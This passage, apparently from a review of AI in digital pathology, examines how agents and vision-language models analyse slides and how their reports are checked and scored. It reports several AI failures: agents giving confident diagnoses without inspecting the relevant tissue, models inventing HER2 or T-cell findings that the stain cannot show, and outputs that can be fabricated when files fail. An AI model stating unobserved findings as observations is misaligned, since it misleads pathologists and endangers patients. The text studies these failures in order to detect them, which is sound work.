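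The catalogue doesn't check whether the workflow suits the question. Pham and Hy (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*, point out that workflow software can correctly run an inappropriate analysis. TIAgent's lymphocyte plan, for example, has no separate step to remove dead tissue or tertiary lymphoid structures, which the scoring guidelines exclude. Unless the tissue model already leaves them out, every operation could work as intended and still produce a different density measure from the one pathologists use.

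A pathologist who reviews the plan before it runs could notice that omission, so plan approval is worth the minute it takes. Reviewing the plan would not have caught CopilotJ's merged nuclei or Codex's threshold, because those errors appear only in the images.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A co-evolving agentic AI system for medical imaging analysis*, go further and let experts inspect and correct the intermediate results. Their system, TissueLab, measured how deeply bowel tumours had invaded the tissue. The agent wrote a method that finds, for each point p on the tumour's boundary, the distance to the nearest point e on the surface lining, and then takes the largest of these distances:

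depth = maximum over p of (minimum over e of |p − e|) × pixel width.

On 105 tumours, the results had a correlation of 0.84 with the pathologists' measurements and an average error of 2.0 mm. Because the formula takes a maximum, one speck of tissue that the software wrongly labels as tumour can set the depth for the whole slide. But the method also returns the two points that determine the depth, so a pathologist can check whether the deepest tissue labelled as tumour really is tumour.

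TissueLab also learns from the experts' corrections. *PathLoop* (2026), a slide-analysis agent with separate planning, execution and judgement stages, stores lessons from past cases and uses them in later ones. This may well improve accuracy, but the same slide can then get a different result later. A laboratory would have to freeze the system before testing it, and test it again after each update.

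Repeating the analysis is the simplest way to detect an unstable result. If each run has an 82% chance of being right and the errors are independent, at least two of three runs will be right about 91% of the time. But the errors often aren't independent. If every run uses HoVer-Net, its mistakes affect every run, so all three can agree on a wrong answer. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* recommends using models from at least two providers, which helps with planning errors but not with errors in a shared tool.

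*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) warns that when defensible analyses take almost no effort, a researcher can run dozens and report only the one with the most attractive result. Researchers should therefore decide the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

Unit tests, which are small automatic checks with a known correct outcome, catch many of the plainer errors. For the lymphocyte request, they could check the following:

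- An artificial image with 200 dark discs gives a count of 200.
- The number of cells in the table matches the number in the report.
- The area analysed matches the area of the stroma, so the agent hasn't quietly dropped part of the data.
- A damaged file produces an error message and no density.

The damaged file directly tests for fabrication, which a score for the final answer can miss. Somebody other than the agent should write these tests. CopilotJ checked its nuclei but still counted the wrong ones, and an agent that misunderstands the request will probably build the same misunderstanding into its own checks.

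Known-answer slides test the entire chain, including the segmentation tools. The laboratory mixes slides with reliable manual counts into the normal work without telling the agent which ones they are. Some should contain no target cells. BIABench's cell-counting task includes empty images so that an agent loses marks for finding cells that aren't there. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a set of tasks in genetics and related fields, tests robustness separately because agents often deliver all the required files, which alone doesn't make the contents trustworthy.

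Showing that failures are rare takes a fair number of such slides. If an agent gets 20 out of 20 right, its true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. If it gets 60 out of 60 right, the limit falls to about 5%.

Even these figures apply only if the agent uses the same workflow on the next slide. If it writes new code each time, its success on the test slides shows only that it usually writes good code, and the code for a particular patient's tumour could still be wrong. For a study or a diagnostic service, it is therefore much safer to have the agent write the workflow once, have people inspect and test it, and run that saved version on every slide. Pham and Hy, who reviewed 109 agents and related systems, found that the ability to plan and run analyses has advanced faster than the ability to replay them. Saving the workflow largely solves the replay problem, and the laboratory can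 test the saved version like any other fixed program.

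## Tracing a statement back to the tissue that supports it

A laboratory can recalculate a number from a saved workflow, but to check a sentence such as "dense lymphocytes at the edge of the tumour, mostly CD8+ T cells", somebody has to find the tissue it describes. Some agents keep a record for this purpose. *PathAgent* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that stores the coordinates, the magnification and a written description of each patch it selects, and the paper calls the resulting answers "fully interpretable".

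Such a trail supports the sentence only if the agent examined the relevant tissue, the stored image comes from the stored coordinates, and the stain can show the claimed finding. On an H&E slide, the example sentence fails the last condition even if its coordinates are accurate, because CD8+ T cells look like other lymphocytes in that stain.

### Whether the agent looked at the right tissue

In *Exploring General-Purpose Autonomous Multimodal Agents for Pathology Report Generation*, Aubreville, Donovan and Bertram (2026) gave two commercial agents, ChatGPT 5.0 in agent mode and H Company's Surfer, access to an ordinary web-based slide viewer. The agents had to diagnose 35 animal tumours and tumour-like growths from one H&E slide each, and describe 13 features of every case, such as the shape of the nuclei and signs of invasion. A veterinary pathologist marked the agents' answers, and a second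 diagnosed the same slides for comparison.

| Information supplied | ChatGPT's wrong descriptions | ChatGPT's correct diagnoses | Surfer's correct diagnoses | Pathologist's correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide only | 336 of 455 | 5.7% | 2.9% | 85.7% |
| Slide, organ and details of the animal | 270 of 455 | 28.6% | 8.6% | 88.6% |
| A pathologist's written description, no slide | – | 68.6% | 68.6% | – |

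Both agents could operate the viewer, but in many cases they never inspected the most relevant parts of the slide. They still gave a diagnosis and a full description every time, often of a tumour common in that species and organ.

The second row is more worrying for anyone who wants to trace a statement. Once ChatGPT had the organ and the animal's details, its statements about invasion were right 51% of the time instead of 20%, although the slide was the same. The extra information may have helped it look in better places on the slide, but some of the newly correct statements were probably guesses, which a reader of the report can't tell apart from observations.

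This was a small test of models that are now old. *EviPathBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used somewhat newer models and tested each stage of the work separately. Ten pathologists marked 17,135 diagnostic paths on 1,822 TCGA slides. Each path is a set of nested boxes at 2.5×, 10× and 40×, with a written finding for each box and a diagnosis for the whole path.

When choosing among four conclusions based on the written findings, the best model scored 93.4%, close to the pathologists' 96.6%. The best score fell to 63.5% when the models had to match an image to one of four descriptions, while the pathologists scored 93.6%. The models did even worse at finding the tissue that matched a description. They had to place a box of the right size on the slide, and their score was the area their box shared with the pathologist's, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. No model averaged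 above 0.09 at any magnification. Always placing the box in the middle of the surrounding region scored 0.25 at 10× and 0.28 at 40×.

The rule has an unfair advantage because the pathologists evidently tended to mark spots near the middle. The test is also strict, since a description can fit tissue that nobody marked. Even so, an overlap below 0.09 means most of the boxes were largely in the wrong place.

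Liao and colleagues then let models search 190 breast cancer slides without a description. A program cut each slide into tiles, the model picked up to six suspicious ones at 2.5×, then up to three inside each of those at 10×, and finally up to two inside each of those at 40×. The share of all tumour tiles that Gemini-3-Flash reached fell from 52.2% to 18.5% to 2.0%. The last figure sounds disastrous, but this schedule allows at most 36 close-ups per slide, so nothing could have scored well. A comparison on 45 of the slides included a searcher that used the pathologists' own outlines:

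| Share of tumour tiles reached | 2.5× | 10× | 40× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.7% | 9.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 54.8% | 19.9% | 2.2% |
| Choice using the pathologists' outlines | 67.1% | 24.7% | 3.0% |

Gemini therefore found about three-quarters of what was possible at 40×. Scoring tiles that a program supplies seems to be much easier for these models than navigating the slide themselves.

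Training a model specifically to navigate slides helps it choose better views. In *Agentic Visual Reasoning in Whole-Slide Pathology Images via Active Perception*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained AdaptivePath on 6,352 patches that pathologists had checked as normal or abnormal. To test its choice of views, they hid its answers and asked pathologists to answer diagnostic questions from the raw images alone. The pathologists were right 82.9% of the time with AdaptivePath's views, 89.7% with views from another pathologist's examination, 50.9% with PathAgent's and 34.3% with random ones. Accuracy fell to 62–70% when they saw AdaptivePath's views at only one magnification, so a single cited patch may not be enough to judge a diagnosis.

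This is a good test of an evidence trail because the reader can't be swayed by the agent's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the agent based its answer on those views.

### Whether the image comes from the stated place

An agent can describe an image correctly but attach the description to the wrong part of the slide. Image pyramids make this an easy mistake. A cluster of lymphocytes 10 mm from the left edge is at pixel 10,000 on a level with 1 µm pixels. A program that looks up pixel 10,000 on a level with 0.25 µm pixels gets tissue 2.5 mm from the edge, which may look similar.

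Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Can an Agent Trust Its Own Zoom?*, built a checker for such errors, called ZoomTrace. It receives a close-up, a lower-magnification reference image of the surrounding tissue, and the location that the close-up supposedly came from. In their tests, the close-up was 512 pixels wide at 0.5 µm per pixel and the reference image 2,048 pixels wide at 2 µm per pixel, so they covered about 0.26 mm and 4.1 mm of tissue. ZoomTrace works as follows:

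1. It shrinks the close-up to 128 pixels, so that a nucleus has the same size in both images.
2. It divides the reference image into 961 overlapping windows of that size and picks the ten whose foundation-model features are most similar to the close-up's.
3. For each of the ten, it matches individual points in the window with points in the close-up and fits a geometric transformation to the pairs. The window's score, s, is the fraction of pairs that fit. The window with the highest score wins, and its transformation gives a more exact location.
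4. It compares the winner with its best rival among the windows that don't overlap it.
5. Only now does it use the claimed location, and measures how far this is from the location it found.

The comparison in step 4 gives the reliability,

r = max(0, 1 − s_rival / s_winner).

If the winner scores 0.80 and the rival 0.20, r is 0.75. If the rival scores 0.72, r is only 0.10, because two separate places fit the close-up almost equally well. ZoomTrace excludes windows that overlap the winner because they can show the same tissue, which would lower r even for a good match. If none of the other nine windows is separate from the winner, ZoomTrace sets r to 1, so a high r can also mean that the search found no rival.

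When r is below a threshold (about 0.50 here), ZoomTrace labels the claim unverifiable. Otherwise, it labels the claim verified if the two locations are within about 0.1 mm of each other, and mismatched if they aren't. Because ZoomTrace considers the claim last, a wrong claim can't bias the search, and ZoomTrace can often supply the correct location.

The team tested ZoomTrace on PyraFault, a benchmark they made from TCGA slides by swapping close-ups in known ways. Of the 503,320 test examples, one in eight had a true claim. ZoomTrace's area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well true claims rank above false ones, was 0.969. Random scores would give 0.125, and the next best method that located the close-up independently reached 0.789. Almost all of this performance comes from comparing the two locations, since the comparison alone, without r, gave 0.968. ZoomTrace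 uses r to decide when to abstain.

At its calibrated threshold, ZoomTrace answered 34% of the examples and abstained on the rest, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.985. The 34% depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. ZoomTrace answered about 67% of the time when the close-up came from somewhere in the reference image, but only 0.8% to 1.9% of the time when it came from elsewhere on the slide or from another slide, as it did in half the examples. It would therefore nearly always label an image from the wrong patient "unverifiable" rather than "mismatched".

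The handling of unverifiable images matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues placed ZoomTrace between a slide viewer and three agents, and sent the agents misplaced images. With only mismatches blocked, the wrong image still got through in 94% to 97% of trials. Setting the threshold for r to zero cut this to between 45% and 54%, and the share of correct verdicts from one agent, Claude Code, rose from 52% to 76%. Another, Codex, was right 99% of the time with or without the check. Blocking every unverifiable image would be safer but would also remove about a third of the correct ones.

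ZoomTrace also performed poorly on lymph node slides from Camelyon. Its AUPRC fell to 0.676, and after recalibration it answered 1.3% of the examples, no better than by chance. The main problem was in step 2, where the ten windows included a good match for only 36% of correctly labelled close-ups, compared with 82% on TCGA. A laboratory would need to test the checker on its own tissue before relying on it.

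A laboratory that still has the slide file can often use a simpler check, cutting out the region at the recorded coordinates again and comparing it with the stored image. The run record should therefore include the slide's identity and pyramid level as well as the coordinates. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this comparison, and it separated true from false claims about as well as ZoomTrace by AUC (0.990 against 0.987), though its AUPRC was lower, at 0.884. It can't identify where a misplaced image came from.

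### What the stain can show

Even the right image from the right place can be unable to support a statement about it. In *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots*, Moonemans, Ram and colleagues (2026) questioned their own model, ANTONI-α, about an H&E slide of a skin lesion. When asked about HER2, the model described a "noticeable staining pattern" that indicated a high level of the protein. The slide had not been stained with a HER2 antibody, so it could not show such a pattern. When asked about the immune cells, the model answered that most were CD4+ T cells, with fewer CD8+ ones.

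The model also reported 10 to 15 mitoses per high-power field where the case notes called them rare. This is an ordinary error, because H&E shows mitoses and a pathologist could recount them. The HER2 and T-cell statements are worse in one respect, because nobody could confirm or refute them from this slide.

However, ANTONI-α refused to give the tumour's KRAS mutation status or a five-year survival rate, and refused again when pressed about KRAS. Its training had included examples of unanswerable questions, such as ones about genetics. The training data also paired pathology reports covering several slides and stains with a single H&E image each. Moonemans and colleagues attribute the inventions to this mismatch. The test covered only one case, so it shows that the error happens but not how often.

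H&E can nevertheless carry some information about HER2. Tumours with and without an excess of the protein differ slightly in appearance on average, and a network can learn the difference. In the *HEROHE Challenge* (2021), a contest to predict HER2 status from H&E alone, the highest AUC was 0.84. *A small HER2 reader for routine H&E slides* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.75 or 0.84 on the contest's slides, depending on which hospital supplied the training slides, but only 0.63 or 0.70 on a set of biopsies. For 85 tumours with an equivocal antibody score of 2+, which doctors must test further for extra copies of the gene, the AUC was 0.76 to 0.79.

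An output such as "HER2-positive, score 0.8" from a model like this is a statistical prediction. The evidence for it is the model's record on similar patients, and no patch on the slide can replace that record. "HER2 staining is strong" describes an observation, so supporting it requires a slide stained for HER2.

| Statement about an H&E slide | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Lymphocytes are dense in the stroma | The cited region, at a magnification that shows the cells |
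| There are ten mitoses per high-power field | The fields, with each mitosis marked |
| Most of the lymphocytes are CD8+ | Immunohistochemistry for CD8 |
| HER2 staining is strong | Immunohistochemistry for HER2 |
| The tumour is probably HER2-positive | The model's tested accuracy and calibration on similar patients |

Better navigation doesn't overcome the limit. AdaptivePath chose useful views but identified the level of HER2 expression only 27.9% of the time, the best result among the systems compared. *SlideChat* (2024) reports that random answers to those questions score 24.4%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AdaptivePath cannot observe findings that need antibody or molecular tests. A fixed rule could catch many unsupported statements before anyone reads them, by comparing each protein or gene named in the text with the list of stains and tests done.

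### Heat maps and cited regions beside a wrong answer

Many programs offer a heat map instead of citing a specific region. In multiple instance learning, the map usually shows how much weight each patch received in the slide's average. A high weight doesn't show which feature of the patch mattered, or whether the patch pushed the answer towards cancer or away from it. A network that relies on one hospital's stain colour could put all its weight on the tumour, and its map could still look right to a pathologist.

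With vision-language models, the map usually shows attention: how strongly the model links a word, such as "lymphocytes", to each patch of the image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, measured how widely it spreads. If p₁ to pₙ are the shares of attention on the n patches, the effective number of patches is

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

which is 1 if all the attention is on one patch and n if it is perfectly even. For every model they tested, N was more than 90% of n. The maps for different words on the same image were also very similar in most models, so a map for "lymphocytes" would look much like one for "tumour nests". Stretching the colour scale can still give such a map a convincing red spot.

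Changing the image tests whether a model uses the tissue more directly than examining its attention does. Attention is only part of the calculation, so a model whose attention is spread out may still be using the tissue. If the model makes the same statement after someone swaps the cited patch for another, the statement didn't depend on that patch. In one example, the pathology model Patho-R1 picked the same correct answer with the right image, an unrelated image, a blank image and no image. Across several sets of pathology questions, Gemini-3-Pro scored 76.0% with the images and 53.5% without them, while guessing would give 32.2%.

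A system's checks on itself can miss statements that the tissue doesn't adequately support. In a case from *PathLoop*, an agent's diagnosis passed a visual consistency test with a score of 0.84. A separate audit step then found too little support for two features behind the diagnosis, tubules and desmoplasia (dense, scar-like tissue around a tumour), and sent the diagnosis back. The revised diagnosis was "invasive ductal carcinoma with desmoplastic features", which still includes desmoplasia.

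Asking the system again doesn't help much either. *SlideBank* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2026) describes a system that explores a slide once, stores what it finds and answers all later questions from that store. The system gave the same answer to reworded questions more than 99% of the time, but answered only 53% of the questions in one benchmark correctly.

SlideBank's records do have a feature worth copying. They mark each finding, such as tumour necrosis, as "present", "absent" or "unknown" in each region, and link each "present" to the patches that support it. The "unknown" status matters because one patch can support "there is invasive cancer here", but "there is no invasive cancer on this slide" depends on all the tissue, including any the agent never opened. To check a negative statement, a reader needs a map of the areas examined and the magnification used for each.

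## Generated pathology reports and how their errors are scored

Checking a generated report one statement at a time is slow and misses findings that the report leaves out. Researchers who compare systems on thousands of slides therefore use a program to score each generated report against a pathologist's report. A score is useful only if it drops when the generated report contains a mistake that matters to the patient, but several popular scores barely drop for such mistakes.

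### How a slide becomes text

Most systems start from a foundation model's features for each patch, but they differ in how they turn thousands of feature lists into a paragraph. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven systems from REG 2025, an international report-generation contest.

Many report generators use a decoder, a network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction* (Halici, Cebeci and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one. Its decoder receives the features of up to 2,500 patches and chooses each token using a weighted average of them, with weights that depend on the text so far. The researchers trained it to predict the next token in thousands of reference reports. Other teams first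 pool all the patches into one list of features, as in multiple instance learning, and the decoder works from that list alone. A finding on only a few patches can then disappear in the average.

A decoder can write fluently about details it cannot detect. Halici and colleagues use only copies of the slide that are at least eight times smaller in each direction. If the original pixels were 0.25 µm wide, a 7 µm nucleus would be less than four pixels across, too small to tell whether the cell is dividing. The system still scored one breast cancer for mitoses, nuclear grade and tubule formation, and all three scores matched the reference. But it gave the same three scores to another slide, where the reference listed only carcinoma in situ (cancer cells still confined to the ducts) and no invasive cancer. This combination of scores is probably common in the training reports.

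A diagnostic tree replaces free writing with a series of questions. The system picks the organ, then a diagnosis that occurs in that organ, then the subtype and grade, and turns the answers into sentences. This makes errors easy to locate, but a mistake about the organ carries into every later step. One team's tree in REG 2025 described a breast lymphoma as "prostate lymphoma".

Gitau, Borak and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Whole Slide Image Report Generation with Graph-Constrained Multiple Instance Learning Workflows*, measured where a report-generating system fails. The system correctly answered 94% of questions about the presence or extent of a finding, 85% about the diagnosis or subtype, and 69% about grades and quantities. On 350 slides from TCGA, it chose the right organ only 64% of the time, and its diagnosis agreed with TCGA's broad label on 62% of the slides where the two could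 be compared. Agreement rose to 93% when the researchers supplied the organ. Hospitals know which organ a biopsy came from, so they can easily avoid this failure.

Retrieval systems find earlier cases with similar slides and reuse their reports. One REG 2025 team gave the retrieved reports to a language model as a guide, and its system did better on rare diagnoses but was less reliable on common ones. Reusing reports risks copying another patient's findings. *CLASP* (Khan, Sumon and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on breast cancer reports from TCGA. The retrieved reports were about the right length, but only 38.7% of their findings were true of the new patient.

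Halici and colleagues also use retrieval as a final check. They compare the generated report with the training reports and replace it with the closest match if the similarity is above 0.85. They call this verification, but it doesn't involve the slide. A report with the wrong cancer grade will closely resemble genuine reports of that grade, so the check would probably confirm the mistake.

### Five kinds of error

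| Error | Reference or slide | Generated report |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | Melanoma in the stomach | Chronic gastritis |
| Omission | Carcinoma in situ with microcalcification | No mention of microcalcification |
| Invention | An H&E slide, not stained for HER2 | HER2 staining |
| Wrong number | Cancer fills 5% of the biopsy | 90% |
| Lost uncertainty | "Favor adenosquamous carcinoma" | Adenocarcinoma, with no qualification |

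The invention comes from the model that Moonemans and colleagues questioned, the omission from Halici and colleagues, and the other three from REG 2025.

When a generated report leaves out uncertainty, the error is easy to miss because the report sounds more helpful. In REG 2025, systems often replaced "fibroepithelial lesion", a broad category of breast growths, with "fibroadenoma" or "phyllodes tumour". A fibroadenoma can often be left alone, whereas surgeons normally remove a phyllodes tumour. If the biopsy can't distinguish them, a report that names one may lead to the wrong treatment.

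The systems also commonly reported atypical ductal hyperplasia as ductal carcinoma in situ. In both conditions, abnormal cells grow inside the milk ducts, and pathologists diagnose carcinoma only when the changes are pronounced and extensive enough. A patient misdiagnosed in this way may have surgery and radiotherapy for a cancer she doesn't have. Lee and colleagues attribute these errors to the systems failing to apply pathologists' cautious threshold.

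### REG 2025: the slides and the reference reports

The organisers of REG 2025 collected 10,494 slides, each paired with a report, from five hospitals in South Korea, Japan, India, Turkey and Germany. The slides cover the breast, bladder, cervix, colon and rectum, lung, prostate and stomach. Teams received 8,494 pairs for training and had to generate reports for two test sets of 1,000 slides each. The training slides and the first test set came from the four Asian hospitals. Half of the second test set came from the German hospital, which supplied no training slides.

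The hospitals' own reports differed in language, terminology and detail, so the organisers rewrote them to a single template. Four trainees screened the cases and three qualified pathologists reviewed them. The template kept the organ, the procedure, the type of disease and, where relevant, its grade. It left out anything the slide can't show, such as a diagnosis that depends on the patient's history. This makes the scoring fair, because systems don't lose marks for omitting information that isn't in the slide, but it also makes the task more like filling in a form than writing a full hospital report.

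The organisers then removed difficult cases in two stages. They first excluded slides with too little tissue, poor focus, poor staining or other technical faults. They then excluded good slides on which the diagnosis was equivocal, such as stomach biopsies on the border between high-grade dysplasia and cancer. Together, these steps removed 15.4% of the collection, or roughly 1,900 of 12,400 cases.

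The systems overcalled atypical ductal hyperplasia even though the organisers had removed the cases they considered equivocal. Hospitals still have to report on such cases, so the error may well be more common in routine work.

### The REG 2025 score

Twenty-four teams submitted reports. The contest ranked them by

score = 0.15 × BLEU + 0.15 × ROUGE + 0.40 × KEY + 0.30 × EMB.

- **BLEU** measures how many of the generated report's sequences of one to four consecutive words also occur in the reference, with a penalty for reports that are too short.
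- **ROUGE** uses the longest series of words that occurs in both reports in the same order, even if other words come in between.
- **KEY** is the number of clinical keywords that occur in both reports, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them.
- **EMB** compares overall meaning. A language model turns each report into a list of numbers, g for the generated report and r for the reference, and the score is their cosine similarity, g·r / (|g| |r|).

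The table gives results on the second test set for the two highest-scoring teams and for two older methods that the organisers ran for comparison.

| System | BLEU | ROUGE | KEY | EMB | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE Lab | 0.693 | 0.857 | 0.809 | 0.977 | 0.849 |
| ICGI | 0.685 | 0.856 | 0.808 | 0.976 | 0.847 |
| MI-Gen | 0.456 | 0.698 | 0.622 | 0.945 | 0.706 |
| HistGen | 0.423 | 0.550 | 0.366 | 0.574 | 0.465 |

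ICGI won the contest with a final score of 0.840 because IMAGINE Lab did badly on the first test set, which counted for 20% of the total.

EMB barely separates good systems from mediocre ones. MI-Gen shared far fewer keywords with the references than ICGI did, but its EMB was only 0.03 lower. This component therefore adds nearly 0.3 to most systems' scores, almost regardless of quality.

Systems generally scored higher on the German slides than on the Asian ones. This is encouraging because none of the training slides came from Germany. But only one German hospital took part, and Lee and colleagues caution that the difference may reflect the mix of cases.

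### How a report with the wrong tumour volume scored 0.975

Lee and colleagues show the reports that ten teams' systems generated for one prostate biopsy. Cancer filled 5% of the tissue, a figure labelled tumour volume in the reports. The Gleason score in the table grades prostate cancer by its growth patterns.

| Generated report | Score |
|---|---|
| Right diagnosis and Gleason score, tumour volume 15%, 90% or 50% | 0.975 |
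| Right diagnosis, wrong Gleason score | About 0.73 |
| "No tumor present" | 0.39–0.41 |

The score ranked the diagnostic errors sensibly, as Lee and colleagues point out. But it barely changed with the stated tumour volume, and the scores for the reports that gave 15%, 90% and 50% differed by at most 0.0002.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a report has 14 words and only the last one, the tumour volume, is wrong. The other 13 words match in order, so ROUGE is 13/14, or 0.93. The BLEU score is

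(13/14 × 12/13 × 11/12 × 10/11)^(1/4) = 0.92.

If KEY and EMB are both 1, the total is 0.977, close to the score these reports received. The volume therefore doesn't seem to have affected KEY. If it had been one of ten keywords, the score would have been about 0.07 lower. BLEU and ROUGE treat 90% and 6% the same way, as words that don't match the reference.

The reports that missed the cancer altogether still received about 0.40, presumably because they named the right organ and procedure and were worded like a prostate report. This makes an average score hard to interpret. A system would average 0.85 if three-quarters of its reports were perfect and the rest missed a cancer and scored 0.40, but it could also average 0.85 if every diagnosis were right and the wording differed a little. Evaluations should therefore report the number of missed cancers separately.

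The systems generally reported tumour volume poorly. On another prostate biopsy, the winning system got the Gleason score right but gave the tumour volume as 90% instead of 50%. The systems can write a percentage that looks like a measurement without measuring anything. A separate segmentation program could supply the number, and researchers could then test it like any other percentage.

### Matching the hospital's style instead of the findings

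TCGA reports keep each hospital's own style, which Khan and colleagues found has a large effect on BLEU. REG 2025 avoided this problem by using the same template for every reference report.

A simple classifier could identify the source hospital for 92.4% of the test slides. Choosing the most typical of 30 random reports from the patient's hospital, without any analysis of the tumour, achieved a BLEU of 0.135, the same as the published result of BiGen, a trained report generator. When the 30 reports were instead those whose findings best matched the patient's, BLEU fell to 0.113. Reports in the hospital's style thus tended to score higher than reports with more accurate findings in another style.

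The basic version of the team's own generator scored only slightly better on findings than listing the same four common findings in every report (F1 of 0.432 versus 0.403). Any study of report generation could include this comparison with almost no extra work.

### HARE and scores from pathologists

A metric needs testing against expert judgement. In *HARE*, Kim, Ong and colleagues (2025) had experts score 600 generated reports from 0 to 5 by comparing them with the original hospital reports.

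| Score | Meaning | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong diagnosis, no correct description | 369 |
| 1 | Wrong diagnosis, some correct description | 71 |
| 2 | Broadly correct diagnosis, such as "malignant" | 90 |
| 3 | Correct diagnosis without the details | 62 |
| 4 | Correct diagnosis with at least one descriptive error | 8 |
| 5 | Complete match | 0 |

These results are a poor guide to current systems. The reports were generated by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, general-purpose models that OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers also shrank each slide image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. If the image covered 25 mm of the slide, each pixel would be 24 µm wide, more than three times the width of a small nucleus. The models could not have distinguished individual cells, and a pathologist would have struggled with the same image.

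The expert scores are more useful for comparing metrics. The HARE metric marks the anatomical sites, antibody markers and diagnoses in both reports, and qualifying words such as "patchy" or "raises the possibility of". It matches these terms by meaning and calculates an F1 score for them. It adds a second F1 score for the links between terms, such as a diagnosis and its qualifier.

| Metric | Correlation with expert scores |
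|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.05 |
| BLEU | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 acting as a judge | 0.18 |
| METEOR, another word-matching metric | 0.27 |
| GREEN, a language-model metric for radiology | 0.44 |
| HARE | 0.61 |

HARE clearly did best, but its correlation of 0.61 with the expert scores accounts for only about 37% of their variation. The comparison also leaves out all 369 reports that scored zero, so it can't show whether HARE gives low scores to worthless reports. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that HARE doesn't explicitly handle negation or uncertainty. It could therefore count "malignancy" as a match when one report diagnoses it and the other rules it out.

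A metric can correlate very highly with expert scores and still be unreliable at choosing the better of two reports. In *A multicenter benchmark and clinically structured metric for coronary CTA report generation* (2026), a metric for reports on scans of the heart's arteries had a correlation of 0.97 with expert scores on 30 cases. But the metric agreed with the experts on which report was better in only 71.9% of 160 pairs. As with the intraclass correlation, a wide range of cases can inflate the correlation, whereas developers often need to choose between two similar systems.

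### The Clinical Report Quality Score

Singh, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *PathReportEval*, propose a metric that compares reports field by field. Software extracts facts such as the diagnosis, grade and tumour volume from both reports, allows for synonyms, and calculates four quantities:

- C, coverage: the share of the reference's fields that the generated report gets right.
- K, key information: the same share for the most important fields, such as the diagnosis.
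- H, hallucination: the share of the generated report's fields that are wrong or absent from the reference.
- D, discordance: among fields that occur in both reports, the share with different values.

The Clinical Report Quality Score (CRQS) combines them:

CRQS = (0.3C + 0.4K − 0.2H − 0.4D) / 0.7.

This is the formula in the paper's appendix. The main text adds 1 − H and 1 − D instead of subtracting H and D. With that version, a perfect report would score 1.86, and the paper's example score of −0.07 would be impossible.

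As an example, suppose a prostate reference has six fields: organ, procedure, diagnosis, Gleason score, grade group and tumour volume. The diagnosis and Gleason score are key fields. The formula gives the following scores for a report with one error.

| Error | CRQS |
|---|---|
| An invented extra finding, such as necrosis | 0.96 |
| Tumour volume missing | 0.93 |
| Tumour volume wrong | 0.79 |
| Gleason score missing | 0.64 |
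| Gleason score wrong | 0.50 |

The penalty for a wrong tumour volume is now 0.21 instead of 0.025, and a wrong value has a larger penalty than a missing one, as it should. But the penalty for invented findings is too small. A false statement that cancer has entered the blood vessels could change a patient's treatment, but its penalty here would be only 0.04.

Nobody yet knows how well CRQS tracks expert judgement. A pathologist helped to choose the fields, and experts checked the extracted facts, but Singh and colleagues don't report how CRQS correlates with experts' scores for whole reports. Their main evidence is two examples. In one, a generated report downgraded a high-grade precancerous lesion of the cervix to a low-grade one, and it scored 0.43 on METEOR and −0.07 on CRQS. In the other, a report correctly described a harmless lymph node reaction in different words, and it scored 0.01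 on METEOR and 0.91 on CRQS. CRQS is plainly better in both cases, but two selected examples can't show how often it is wrong.

Singh and colleagues also tested four report generators on three datasets. Average CRQS was about 0.70 on REG 2025 slides, 0.28 on the more varied HistAI collection and 0.19 on TCGA, where about half the extracted facts were wrong or absent from the reference. Scores varied far more between datasets than between generators, which were within 0.02 of one another on each dataset. Some of the facts counted as hallucinations may be correct findings that the pathologist didn't mention.

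Results for the same method can also vary widely between studies. HistGen had a BLEU of 0.42 in the comparison by Lee and colleagues and 0.76 in the one by Singh and colleagues, although both used REG 2025 data. Singh and colleagues rebuilt the method in their own software and used a different test set, and either change could explain the difference.

### A checking loop

Instead of scoring errors afterwards, a system can look for them before it delivers the report. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *QCAgent*, combine several existing models for this purpose:

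1. The slide-level model PRISM writes a draft, and Patho-R1 describes a varied sample of patches.
2. A language model compares the report with a checklist and lists the missing items.
3. For each missing item that an image could show, it writes a search phrase, such as one for cancer in the lymphatic or blood vessels.
4. A model that matches text with images finds the three patches that fit the phrase best.
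5. Patho-R1 describes these patches, and the language model revises the report.

The loop runs up to three times. The instructions forbid made-up data and require the system to leave out anything it can't verify.

On stomach cancers from TCGA, the share of important fields that the report covered rose from 32% in PRISM's draft to 63% after QCAgent revised it. Coverage doesn't measure whether the fields were correct, however, and the revised reports were much longer. The comparison also favored QCAgent. In all three published examples, PRISM named the wrong organ and QCAgent named the stomach, probably because QCAgent's instructions included information about the dataset.

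The team's own tests raise further doubts. Removing the targeted search lowered field coverage only from 66.9% to 64.4%, and removing Patho-R1, the model that describes the patches, raised it to 73.1%. The system can therefore cover more fields with less evidence from the slide, which a checking loop should prevent. The search is also risky because it returns three patches for "vascular invasion" even if the slide contains none.

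One revised report described the surgical margins at both ends as free of tumour. The reference contained no information about margins, and a single slide is unlikely to show both. In another report, the system listed vascular invasion as undetermined when the reference listed it as present. This is still an omission, but a much safer one, because the reader knows to look. Experts have not yet evaluated the reports, so for now the loop is best regarded as a way to flag missing items for a pathologist.

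### Templates and fields left blank

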